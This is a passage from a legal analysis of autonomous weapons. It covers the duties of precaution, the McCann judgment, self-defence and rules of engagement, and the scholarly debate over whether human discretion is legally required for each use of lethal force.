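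Most of these duties depend on what is feasible, which several governments define as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. An army with a drone overhead can check a building more thoroughly than a patrol under fire. Quéguiner argues in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the precautions are still clear standards of conduct, and that their flexible wording allows for the mistakes and misjudgements that are inevitable in war.

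Under Article 57, attackers must also call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they have chosen a civilian or specially protected target, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. According to Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from a Swedish aid organisation, parties to a conflict cannot rely only on earlier estimates of harm and must account for changes on the ground. A pilot who sees a bus drive onto the target bridge seconds before releasing a bomb must hold fire, however careful the planning was.

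The treaty does not specify to whom the change must become apparent. If a loitering munition is out of radio contact when the bus arrives, its sensors may record the bus but no person will know about it. One could argue that nobody has broken the rule because nothing has become apparent, but that reading would let an attacker avoid the duty by choosing a weapon that nobody can watch.

The other precautions make that reading hard to defend. A reviewer can ask whether it was feasible to use a weapon with a radio link, a smaller search area or a shorter time limit. The reviewer would then be judging the decision to launch an unsupervised weapon among civilians, whose movements are always likely to change.

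### *McCann* and the planning of an operation

Human rights law sets a stricter test for police operations, including those in which soldiers help the police. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, state agents may use potentially lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for a few purposes, such as defending a person from unlawful violence. The most important judgment for autonomous weapons is the European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), although the case involved none.

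Early in 1988 the British authorities learned that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) was planning an attack in Gibraltar. Intelligence officers expected three of its members to set off a car bomb at a military ceremony on 8 March. The Ministry of Defence sent soldiers from the SAS, a special forces regiment, to help the local police arrest them. Under their written rules, the soldiers could open fire only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was endangering life or about to do so, and if there was no other way to prevent it.

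The four soldiers who later fired left a midnight briefing convinced that the bomb would be a "button job", meaning that a suspect could detonate it by radio at the press of a button. Their superiors also told them that the suspects would probably do this if challenged.

On 6 March the three suspects, Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage, entered Gibraltar. Savage parked a car, and an observer saw him fiddle with something inside it before he left. A bomb-disposal soldier looked at the car from the outside, thought the aerial was out of place and reported a suspected bomb. When the report reached the four soldiers, they understood it as a definite identification of a bomb.

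Two soldiers approached McCann and Farrell, saw hand movements that they thought were an attempt to detonate the bomb, and shot them both. Seconds later, the other two soldiers shot Savage when he spun round and moved his arm towards his jacket pocket. All four soldiers fired to kill, and twenty-nine bullets hit the three suspects. None of the suspects had a gun or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb. Investigators later found a large quantity of the group's explosives in Spain.

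A jury in Gibraltar heard 79 witnesses and decided by nine votes to two that the killings were lawful. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time examined complaints before the Court did, found no violation by eleven votes to six.

All nineteen judges of the Court agreed that the soldiers had honestly believed they had to shoot. The Court held that force may be justified if it rests on an honest belief that seems valid "for good reasons" at the time, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. It reasoned that any other rule would place an unrealistic burden on the state and its officers. It therefore found that the soldiers' actions did not in themselves violate the right to life.

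The Court then examined the conduct of the people who had planned and controlled the operation, and found by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated Article 2. The authorities had let the suspects cross the border despite having their names and photographs, a surveillance team at the crossing and an arrest group nearby. They had made too little allowance for other explanations, including the possibility that the three had come two days early to look around. They had also presented "a series of working hypotheses" to the soldiers as certainties, which made lethal force almost unavoidable.

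The judges were especially critical because the soldiers were trained to keep shooting, once they had opened fire, until the suspect was dead. People who react automatically need more reliable information. The Court called the shooting a "reflex action" that lacked the caution it expected even against dangerous terrorists. By contrast, the firearms instructions for the police had stressed each officer's responsibility in the conditions at the moment of engagement.

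The nine dissenting judges accused the majority of hindsight, because the authorities had to act on incomplete information while the suspects were trying hard to conceal their plans. The objection has some force, since the majority accepted that the mistaken assumptions had been possible hypotheses at the time. But the majority mainly criticised the planners for leaving no margin for error, and the planners could have seen the need for one before anyone fired.

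The European Court of Human Rights has since made it easier to excuse the person who fires. *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* concerned Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot dead in 2005 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. The judges explained that a court should assess an officer's "good reasons" from the officer's own standpoint. British prosecutors charged no individual officer with the killing, but in 2007 a jury convicted the police force of a health and safety offence over how it ran the operation.

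These cases allow a reviewer to examine the decisions of an autonomous weapon's designers and commanders. Suppose a sentry gun at a public building fires because its software classifies a hand movement as an attempt to detonate a bomb. Like the soldiers in Gibraltar, the gun would be acting on a hypothesis that someone else had treated as certain. A court could ask who set the threshold, what innocent movements they had tested, and why the gun could not wait for confirmation.

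Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, goes further, arguing that people must be personally engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities, because human rights law requires a justification for each individual target. *McCann* indirectly supports her, since the Court criticised automatic reactions. Saxon, writing about armed conflict, thinks human involvement is unnecessary for instinctive behaviour such as close-quarters combat. The Court's reasoning suggests that this exception should not extend to policing, because instinctive shooting was part of the problem in *McCann*.

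### Self-defence before a criminal court

A person on trial for an international crime may plead self-defence. The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, defines this defence in Article 31(1)(c). The accused must have acted reasonably to defend someone against an imminent and unlawful use of force, in a way proportionate to the danger. If the charge is a war crime, the defence also covers property that is essential for survival or for accomplishing a military mission.

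Taking part in a defensive military operation is not enough to establish the defence. A soldier whose country is lawfully resisting an invasion can still be guilty of shooting a prisoner. The judges have to identify the particular attack the soldier faced and decide whether the response was reasonable.

The wording suggests that the attack must have been real. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused only if it removes the mental element of the crime, and lawyers disagree about whether this covers someone who wrongly believed they were facing an attack. The Gibraltar soldiers' honest belief might therefore have protected them less reliably at the International Criminal Court than it did in Strasbourg.

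Autonomous weapons make it harder to decide when the danger must be imminent. An officer who switches on a ship's gun as a missile approaches clearly acts against an imminent attack. If the officer switched the gun on a month before it killed a fisherman, the defence would have to argue that the relevant conduct lasted until the gun fired. The Statute does not address this. It allows force to protect people and certain property, so if an uncrewed weapon fired only to prevent its own destruction, the officer would have to show that the weapon was essential to the mission.

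### Hostile intent and unit self-defence

Soldiers on operations usually apply rules of engagement, which are military orders about when, where, how and against whom they may use force. These rules can be stricter than the law but cannot authorise what it forbids. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) made this point after Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, complained of "stupid rules of engagement" during the war with Iran. The standing rules for American forces took effect on 13 June 2005, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), and *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) describes them as still the main reference.

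The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Under these rules, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force, though under the rules "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. American forces must judge whether a use of force is imminent from all the facts and circumstances they know at the time.

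Soldiers infer hostile intent from conduct because nobody can observe it directly. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores a signal to stop, the driver may be a bomber or a father taking a sick child to hospital. The soldiers may consider the distance, the driver's behaviour and whether a similar car exploded there the day before. A sensor can measure the car's speed precisely, but speed alone does not distinguish between the two drivers.

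The authority to respond belongs to people of a particular rank or role. A commander has both the right and the duty to exercise unit self-defence. Individual soldiers may defend themselves, but their commander may limit that right. *Response to Questions asked during the Informational Hearing*, a document on the Oregon legislature's website, contains a rule for domestic duty that also limits it. A weapon is neither a commander nor a soldier, so if software fires on signs of hostile intent, it carries out a commander's earlier decision about which signs were enough. No life is at risk aboard an uncrewed weapon, so its commander can often have it wait for a clearer threat.

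Under the standing rules, once a competent authority has declared an enemy force hostile, American troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act or evidence of hostile intent, although the laws of war still apply. This rule may be easier for a machine to apply because the machine has to recognise a type of tank or uniform rather than interpret behaviour.

Critics think the rules confuse these two bases. Corn, in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, argues that the rules' self-defence provisions are left over from the Cold War and do not match the legal authority on which small units rely. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) adds that many soldiers came to see self-defence as their legal basis for using force in Iraq and Afghanistan, partly because the rules have only one standard for targeting people by their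 conduct. If programmers turned that standard into a target profile, they could build the same confusion into a weapon.

A government can also replace part of the judgement with a rule. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that new Pentagon guidance on protecting bases in the United States treats unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat. The guidance also lets commanders engage drones beyond the base's fence, which earlier guidance did not. Detecting a drone above a base is much easier than working out what its pilot intends, so the rule is easier to automate. However, it may also treat a careless hobbyist as a threat.

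### Facts, beliefs and values

Only parts of these tests depend on honest belief, which a machine does not have. The table separates those parts from questions of fact and from the value judgements that remain when the facts are known.

| Test | Facts | Belief or available information | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military necessity in destroying property | What the attacker destroyed, and how this could hinder the enemy | The conditions as they appeared to the commander, and an honest conclusion from them | Whether the need was urgent enough |
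| Proportionality in attack | The target, the people nearby and the weapon's likely effects | What a reasonably well-informed person could have expected | Whether the civilian harm was excessive |
| Precautions | The steps the attacker took to verify, choose and stop | What was feasible and apparent at the time | How much delay or military risk to accept in order to spare civilians |
| Absolute necessity in human rights law | How the authorities planned, briefed and trained | The shooter's honest belief, held for good reasons | Whether the planners left enough room for error |
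| Self-defence under Article 31(1)(c) | An imminent and unlawful use of force | Possibly a mistaken belief in an attack | Whether the response was reasonable and proportionate |
| Hostile intent | The other person's conduct | The facts known to the forces at the time | How much risk to accept before firing |

The *Galić* test can still apply when the weapon has no mind, because the reasonable person in the test is hypothetical. A reviewer can place that person in the position of the officer who activated the weapon, with the information the officer had. It is less clear how to treat information the weapon gathers after activation. If the weapon sends pictures to a supervisor, they are available to that supervisor. If the pictures stay in its memory until it explodes, no person could have used them, although the designers might have programmed the weapon to use them.

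An honest belief mainly helps the person who fired. The Court in *McCann* excused the soldiers because they honestly believed, with good reason given the information they had, that they had to shoot. A gun that fires by itself can do so without anyone holding such a belief at that moment. The people who chose its firing threshold may have had months to consider false alarms, so a court has less reason to forgive their errors. They could still show that they tested the gun properly and that no reasonable designer would have foreseen the failure.

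Better sensors would help establish the facts but would not settle the value judgements. A weapon might estimate accurately that an attack will kill five civilians, but someone still has to decide whether five deaths are excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the target. An officer can set a limit of five before launch, but the same limit would then apply whether the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town or an empty lorry.

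## The view that the law requires a human to decide

Some lawyers hold that a person must consider each use of lethal force at the time, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Before launch, for example, an officer might limit a weapon to five civilian deaths. These lawyers consider this unlawful even if the limit is sensible and the weapon stays within it, because the officer has decided without having seen the people affected.

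The international lawyers Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) gave this view its most developed legal form in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*. They found the existing debate unsatisfying. One camp argued from results and would welcome a weapon that protected civilians better than soldiers do. The other rejected killing by machine whatever the results, so it had to prefer soldiers even if machines would kill fewer people. Lieblich and Benvenisti instead looked for an objection in the law that governs officials.

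### War as an exercise of executive power

Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, presented the argument to government experts at the UN in Geneva. The Lieber Code of 1863 treated the citizens of a hostile country as enemies who had to bear the hardships of war. Under the Code, war was a struggle between nations, and neither side owed a fair decision to individuals on the other. Lieblich argues that this picture is out of date because in most wars now a state fights an armed group, often in a place where no government can protect the inhabitants. The attacking state may be the only body able to protect them, and it also decides which of them its forces will put at risk. It therefore holds power over them much as a government does over the people it rules.

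People under a government's power can expect more than a correct result. Administrative law, which controls how officials use their powers, requires an official with discretion to consider each case in light of the power's purpose and the people the decision will affect. An official who has bound that discretion in advance breaches this duty, even if properly considering the case would have led to the same decision. Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty. Considering someone's case shows respect for that person, and it leads to better decisions in the long run because nobody can foresee every complication, although a fixed rule may do well in a particular case.

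He connects the duty to the laws of war through Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. He reads these words as a duty to exercise discretion continuously, from planning until someone pulls the trigger. In his view, the ban on arbitrary killing in human rights law supports the same reading.

An autonomous weapon would have to perform the duty itself at that last moment, and Lieblich thinks it cannot. People have fixed its responses beforehand, and it lacks metacognition (the ability to reflect on one's own reasoning), which he considers essential to true discretion. When it kills, the state has killed someone whose case nobody considered. Lieblich thinks this is unlawful even if the weapon's immediate results are acceptable under the laws of war.

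Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that the programmers exercised discretion when they wrote the software. Lieblich's objection is precisely that they did so before anyone knew the circumstances. Supporters also point to the discretion of the commander who launches the weapon. Lieblich answers that the commander is unlikely to be able to predict what a weapon will do if it is sophisticated enough to meet the law's complex standards, and that a weapon the commander can predict exactly is too simple to meet them. He adds that if someone can adjust the weapon until the last minute, it may not be autonomous.

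This dilemma is too sweeping, because the sophistication a weapon needs depends on where the commander uses it. A crew can predict fairly well how a Phalanx will respond to a missile far out at sea, and the gun doesn't need to recognise civilians if there are none nearby. Lieblich replies that such empty battlefields are rare, which may be true on land but is less true at sea. His last point also narrows the argument, because under the Pentagon's definition a weapon is still autonomous when a supervisor can stop it.

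The conclusion also depends on what machines can do. In the chapter's abstract, the two lawyers say that machines would be incapable of true discretion "at least in the foreseeable future". Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes a passage from the chapter in which they argue that human decisions made beforehand control a machine's "inner deliberation". This describes a Harpy better than a learned model, where the objection has to be that nobody exercised discretion, rather than that somebody restricted it beforehand. Today's language models can also discuss whether an unusual case falls outside the purpose of a rule. Lieblich gave the experts in Geneva no test for whether a machine that did this well would have true discretion.

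### Does administrative law protect people on the other side?

National administrative law mainly protects people from the officials who govern them, and no treaty extends it to the battlefield, so Lieblich and Benvenisti have to argue by analogy. Lieblich adds that foreign civilians have the same moral worth as a state's own, so the state may not treat them in ways it would never treat its citizens. As evidence he cites a 1995 European Union directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The directive is weak evidence about war because it excluded defence and state security, and it let member states authorise automated decisions by law if they provided safeguards.

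Human rights cases support the analogy better, at least for civilians. Lieblich cites *Al-Skeini* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain owed human rights duties to Iraqis whom its soldiers killed while Britain was responsible for security in Basra. In 2021, however, the Court held that the active fighting between Russia and Georgia in 2008 fell outside Russia's jurisdiction, and so outside the reach of its human rights duties. In 2025 it held that Russia's military attacks in Ukraine fell within that jurisdiction. The 2025 judgment makes it easier to argue that an attacking state owes something to individuals on the other side before it controls their territory. But it owes them only respect for their human rights, which is less than an official owes a citizen.

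Lieblich is more cautious about enemy combatants. He points out that a known terrorist keeps some claim to proper treatment by the state, and that the usual moral justification for killing enemy soldiers is that they pose a threat. If so, somebody should be able to consider whether a particular soldier still does. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Israel's Supreme Court that the army must, where possible, arrest civilians who take part in fighting instead of killing them. Some scholars would extend a similar duty to enemy soldiers, though Lieblich accepts that this may not yet be law.

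The established rules count against Lieblich here. As Heller notes, an attacker may target a uniformed soldier anywhere and at any time, and need only recognise the uniform. The duty of constant care does not help his case, because it protects civilians. Lieblich's best example is a soldier whom nobody may attack because wounds or surrender have put him out of the fight. Recognising such a soldier takes judgement about the facts, but not discretion in the strict sense, because the attacker has no choice once the facts are clear. A critic can reply that a machine might learn to make that judgement well.

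Heller draws the opposite conclusion from the constant-care clause. He argues that it would oblige a state to use an autonomous weapon if the weapon would reduce civilian casualties. The clause requires care throughout an operation but does not specify whether a person must decide afresh on each target, so its wording does not settle the matter for either side.

The claim that war resembles government also applies less well than it once did. Russia and Ukraine are states with large armies, and Heller reports that both have used drones that can attack without human intervention, although it is unclear whether the drones have done so. Each country has a government that can try to protect its citizens, so the gap in protection that Lieblich describes is smaller than in a failed state. His argument still applies to strikes on armed groups in places such as Yemen.

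### Policies, exceptions and orders

Officials could not work without general policies, so administrative law cannot forbid every decision made in advance. Lieblich's authority for the rule against binding discretion is *British Oxygen*, a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A ministry could give grants towards the cost of industrial equipment, but had decided not to fund any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and the ministry refused to contribute. The judges upheld the refusal because a large authority may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

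On this reading, a state may decide in advance that hostile radars are targets, as long as somebody can still make an exception. If refugees camp beside a radar after an army has launched a Harpy that it cannot contact, nobody can call the weapon off. A supervised gun avoids this problem if the supervisor has enough time and information to intervene. *British Oxygen* therefore supports a narrower rule than the one Lieblich wants, because it does not require a person to make every final decision.

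The comparison with administrative law is imperfect. A company can write to a ministry, but the target of an attack usually cannot plead with anyone, so a duty to listen would have to become a duty to look for exceptions, which is harder to perform and easier to neglect. Administrative lawyers also worry mainly about policies that work against the individual. An army that forbids all strikes on hospitals has bound its discretion too, but its policy protects patients.

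Engineers might program the weapon to make the exceptions itself, by holding fire in situations too complex for it. Lieblich objects that recognising a complex situation already takes discretion. This is true if the weapon must understand what is unusual about a scene. It could instead hold fire whenever it detects anything it has not been trained to ignore. That takes less understanding but would leave many lawful targets unattacked. The weapon would still fail if its sensors could not detect the refugees.

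Armies also depend on orders, which settle a matter so that subordinates need not reconsider it. A gunner ordered to shell a crossroads does not usually repeat the commander's assessment of civilian harm. If the duty to exercise discretion allows for this, it cannot require a fresh assessment by whoever fires. Lieblich and Benvenisti could answer that the gunner remains a safeguard, since a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order and can stop on seeing a school bus at the crossroads. This is persuasive where gunners can see the target, but artillery crews often cannot see theirs.

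Sari reaches part of Lieblich's conclusion without relying on administrative law. In his view, the duties to verify a target and to weigh civilian harm both last at least until the weapon has found a particular target. An attacker could meet these duties by having the weapon send its sensor data to a person, by leaving the assessment to the machine, or by programming the weapon to break off its attack when it detects a risk to civilians. Only the first option returns the decision to a human. Sari thinks that current AI cannot make the assessment itself and that programming the weapon to break off would make it much less useful, but he does not treat either option as unlawful in principle.

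The UN draft text of June 2026 comes closer to Lieblich and Benvenisti's position. It would require a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement of targets. The provision Sari quotes does not specify when the human must make this assessment.

### Missiles, torpedoes and mines

Critics object that firing a bullet, an artillery shell or a long-range missile also fixes the outcome in advance, yet armies may lawfully use these weapons. Lieblich answers that the time between firing and impact is negligible, so circumstances are very unlikely to change in a way that calls for a new decision. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, may operate for long periods during which circumstances do change.

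This answer works for a bullet but less well for a missile. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a guided weapon at a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge just before impact, and at least ten people died. A cruise missile may fly for more than an hour, which is longer than some autonomous weapons need to find a target. But the missile's user knows which place it will hit and can study that place beforehand.

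Heller lists older weapons and tactics that leave even the particular target open. A helicopter crew that detects a submarine can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which attacks any submarine it finds within range. The CAPTOR, a Cold War deep-water mine, listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came close. Soldiers use barrage fire to fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular. Heller uses these examples against an ICRC argument that an attacker's intent should be directly linked to the outcome, but they also count against a general ban on bound discretion.

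Lieblich's time test would distinguish the torpedo, which runs for minutes, and the shells, which land within seconds or minutes, from the mine, which could wait for months. A Phalanx would pass the test if its crew switched it on as a missile approached, but fail if they left it on unattended for a week. Under this test, a weapon's lawfulness would depend on how long it operates and how much its surroundings may change. People can limit both in advance, as the ICRC proposes, without making each decision themselves.

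Lieblich accepts the comparison with landmines but suggests that landmines may themselves be indiscriminate, precisely because they bind discretion. States have not generally taken that view. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines binds only the states that joined it, and a 1996 protocol allows armies to lay mines under conditions such as recording where they are. States therefore seem to regard a weapon that acts long after its user has left as dangerous, but not as unlawful in itself.

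He also argues that autonomous weapons are worse than mines in one respect. A commander knows that a mine has no intelligence and will lay it carefully, but may trust a sophisticated weapon to make decisions that the law requires of the commander. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about how commanders behave. Training or strict orders could reduce the danger, but they would not answer Lieblich's objection that the weapon cannot exercise discretion.

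### Human Rights Watch and the argument from dignity

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) quotes the report's conclusion that these weapons would fail to meet legal standards and would undermine "essential non-legal safeguards for civilians". According to Human Rights Watch, a soldier can often tell whether someone means harm by understanding that person's emotions, but a machine cannot do this because it has no emotions. Heller replies that attackers often need only recognise uniforms or observe behaviour.

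Much of this case rests on a prediction that machines will perform badly, so better machines would weaken it. But Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument would still hold if machines became more accurate, as long as they still lacked true discretion.

The argument from dignity would hold even then. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought that a human being should "decide afresh" each time whether to use force, even if a machine would be more accurate. Heyns (2017) called killing by autonomous weapons "death by algorithm" and argued that a machine treats its victim as an object, and that the victim has no way, "futile or not", to appeal to the enemy's humanity. His argument concerns what happens between the killer and the person killed, while Lieblich and Benvenisti treat dignity as one of two reasons for a duty that officials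 owe when they use their powers.

Heller's main objection to the dignity argument is that modern armies already kill people they know only as targets. The crew of a B-52 bombing from 25,000 feet cannot see the people below as individuals. In "signature strikes", American drones have attacked groups of unidentified men whose behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism. Someone about to die from a distant missile cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose the target. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue similarly against the related claim that killing is honourable only if the killer takes a risk, because it would also rule out drones, cruise missiles and high-altitude bombing.

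A supporter of the dignity argument could accept the comparison and condemn signature strikes too. Heller concedes that nobody can refute the argument from outside, because people either accept its premises or do not. He thinks most would give up the principle if the machine killed far fewer civilians.

### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume that autonomous weapons can follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers, but object that such weapons would use force whenever the law allowed it. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack enemy soldiers but never require them to, and Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom not to attack is essential to keeping war humane.

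Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this and similar stories in a discussion of "naked soldiers", all of whom the enemy could lawfully have killed.

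Others have used such stories to argue that soldiers need compassion, and critics answer that soldiers also feel anger and hatred. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by defending the freedom to choose, whether a soldier holds fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim. If machines took over, they argue, armies might always use all the force the law permits, and the people under attack would lose the hope that someone might relent. Shany and Shereshevsky treat that hope as part of human dignity, because people need to believe that their lives are not fixed in advance.

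The argument from human choice is still partly open to the critics' answer. A soldier who can choose to spare a lawful target can also choose to shoot an unlawful one, and a machine that always obeyed the law would do neither. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that the argument would be weaker if engineers could build a weapon that imitated human restraint, though they see little sign that states plan to build one.

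An army could restrain an autonomous weapon more simply by giving it a narrower target profile than the law allows, such as one that includes tanks but not men on foot. This would not reproduce Orwell's change of heart, but it would answer the fear that autonomous weapons must use all the force the law permits.

It is also uncertain whose freedom to hold fire the law protects. The laws of war let a party to a conflict spare a lawful target, but a soldier who disobeys a lawful order to fire may be punished under national law. Shany and Shereshevsky place the choice with the soldier and others in the chain of command. A commander who decides not to launch an autonomous weapon exercises the same freedom, but without seeing the person who might be spared.

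#### From a moral argument to a legal duty

Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that no rule in the laws of war expressly requires human control. One could derive the requirement from the general principle of humanity, including the Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old that refers to "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience. In 2009, the ICRC similarly used the principles of humanity and military necessity to argue for a duty to use the least harmful means against lawful targets, but key states and many commentators rejected the argument. Shany and Shereshevsky also warn that governments could interpret military necessity just as freely, for instance to justify attacks on an armed group's financial assets. They would prefer a new treaty, but negotiations have been slow.

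Shany and Shereshevsky therefore turn to human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany and Heyns were then members, considered autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". It said that countries should not put them into operation until their use has been shown to conform with the right to life. Where human rights law and the laws of war conflict on the battlefield, the laws of war normally prevail because they are more specific. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that there is no conflict here because the laws of war do not deal with the indignity of being killed by a machine, just as they do not deal with data protection. In their view, this makes human rights law the more specific law on this point.

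The 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons makes this difficult to accept. The International Court of Justice found that no weapon needs specific authorisation to be lawful, so where the laws of war are silent, states may be free to act. It also held that in hostilities those laws determine whether a killing is arbitrary. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that states may not adopt their interpretation and that the Committee left the hard questions open. In practice, they would allow a weapon if the state met a heavy burden of proof, showing in its legal review that the weapon would improve compliance with the law enough to make up for the loss of human choice.

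#### Supervised weapons and decision-support systems

Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during an engagement. Supervised autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can therefore meet their definition. Shany and Shereshevsky imagine software that shows a commander where in a residential building an enemy has hidden weapons and reports with certainty that no civilians are there. The commander may be unlikely to question this in the middle of a battle, but they argue that the commander still has a choice, and that accepting the software's advice is one way to exercise it. They compare the commander to soldiers whom courts hold responsible for their crimes despite pressure from comrades and superiors. They leave open whether such software is accurate enough to be lawful.

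An army could satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky by giving a tired operator a button that cancels the strike. Lieblich and Benvenisti's reasoning is more demanding, because an operator who approves every proposal without reading it is free to refuse but has not considered anyone's case. Under their reasoning, the army would also have to give the operator enough time and information to think about the person being targeted.

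## The view that the law judges conduct, whoever or whatever decides

Other lawyers read the laws of war as rules about conduct, so they would not ask whether the operator had considered the target's case. In their view, if an attacker strikes a lawful target, takes feasible precautions and expects no excessive civilian harm, the strike is lawful whether a person or a machine picked the target.

Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, took this position in a 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. He developed it the same year with Jeffrey Thurnher, an army officer who taught law at the college. They believed that no fully autonomous weapon had yet gone beyond the design stage. That was doubtful even then, because the Harpy had been in service for years, but their legal argument does not depend on that belief.

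### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt's main complaint is that Human Rights Watch confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. A rifle is lawful, although a soldier can use it to murder a prisoner. A biological weapon is unlawful even against enemy troops. Schmitt thinks almost all autonomous weapons, like the rifle, are lawful weapons that can be used unlawfully.

Where no treaty bans a particular weapon, he recognises two grounds for calling it unlawful in itself. One is that it causes unnecessary suffering, meaning injury to combatants that serves no military purpose. This depends on what the weapon does to people, so autonomy hardly matters. An aircraft carrying bombs whose fragments surgeons cannot find would be unlawful whether or not it had a crew.

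The other ground is that the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim it properly or control its effects. Schmitt and Thurnher's example is autonomous software that attacks networks shared by soldiers and civilians, using code that is likely to spread through the civilian part.

Inaccuracy alone does not make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. Iraq's Scud missile attacks on cities during the Gulf War of 1990–91 were unlawful because the missiles could not reliably hit the military targets there, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may be lawful, since an army could use it against tanks in a remote desert, or a navy could launch it from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. Its users must be able to confine it to such an area, and arguably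 to a limited time, because few places stay empty of civilians. A weapon designed to hunt people in cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell civilians from soldiers.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that existing law already forbids all autonomous weapons. It does not answer Lieblich and Benvenisti's later objection, which concerns the duty to exercise discretion and would apply even to a very accurate weapon.

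### The decision to deploy

Schmitt and Thurnher do answer a related objection, that judgements about excessive harm or reasonable doubt are partly subjective. They thought machines unlikely to make such judgements in the foreseeable future, but they argue that people would make them in advance. An engineer or officer would consider the relevant circumstances and set a limit, such as the greatest civilian harm the weapon may cause in destroying a tank. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a limit of one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the weapon calculated that an attack would exceed the limit, it would break off or refer the decision to an operator.

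Schmitt and Thurnher treat the commander's decision to order the weapon into battle as the decisive one. The commander must know the weapon's range, blast radius and programmed limits, and must judge whether, with those limits, it will act lawfully in that place. If the limits are too permissive for the circumstances and nobody can change them, the commander must not use the weapon. Reviewers would later apply the reasonable commander standard to the decision to deploy.

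Their argument already contains several restrictions. The longer a weapon operates after anyone last adjusted it, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. For example, civilians' movements around an area may have changed since the army studied them to program the weapon. Limits on civilian harm must be either very conservative or adjustable. The duty of precaution also forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would harm fewer civilians with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator.

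The duty to choose the less harmful weapon can also favour autonomous weapons. If one had better sensors than any crewed alternative, a ban would leave commanders with weapons that killed more civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher insist that the law may not demand more of machines than of people, and they cite human mistakes. In 1994, US fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two American Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1988, the computers of the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed that Iran Air Flight 655 was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

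These cases prove that people misread good information, but not that a machine would have done better. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, instead treats the *Vincennes* incident as a warning about computers, because the crew relied on reports from the ship's Aegis system when they mistook the airliner for a military aircraft. The two accounts are compatible, since the altitude information could have been right even though the identification was wrong. Leys also notes that Patriot batteries have killed friendly forces.

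### Soldiers as autonomous systems

Corn (2016) argues in *Autonomous weapons systems* that every soldier is already an autonomous weapon system. Commanders cannot see how their soldiers reason, and no training can prepare soldiers for everything they will meet. Some commit crimes that nobody predicted, as US Staff Sergeant Robert Bales did when he massacred villagers in Kandahar in 2012. Armies may still lawfully send soldiers into battle because training, supervision and discipline give good reason to expect them to obey the law.

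Corn wants at least as much confidence in a machine, but a commander in the field cannot get it in the same way. He compares an autonomous weapon to a recruit who arrives at the front straight from basic training. The commander has to trust the people who trained the recruit. Corn admits that this comparison fails, because a recruit starts learning from officers and comrades on the first day, while the commander has no such influence on the weapon.

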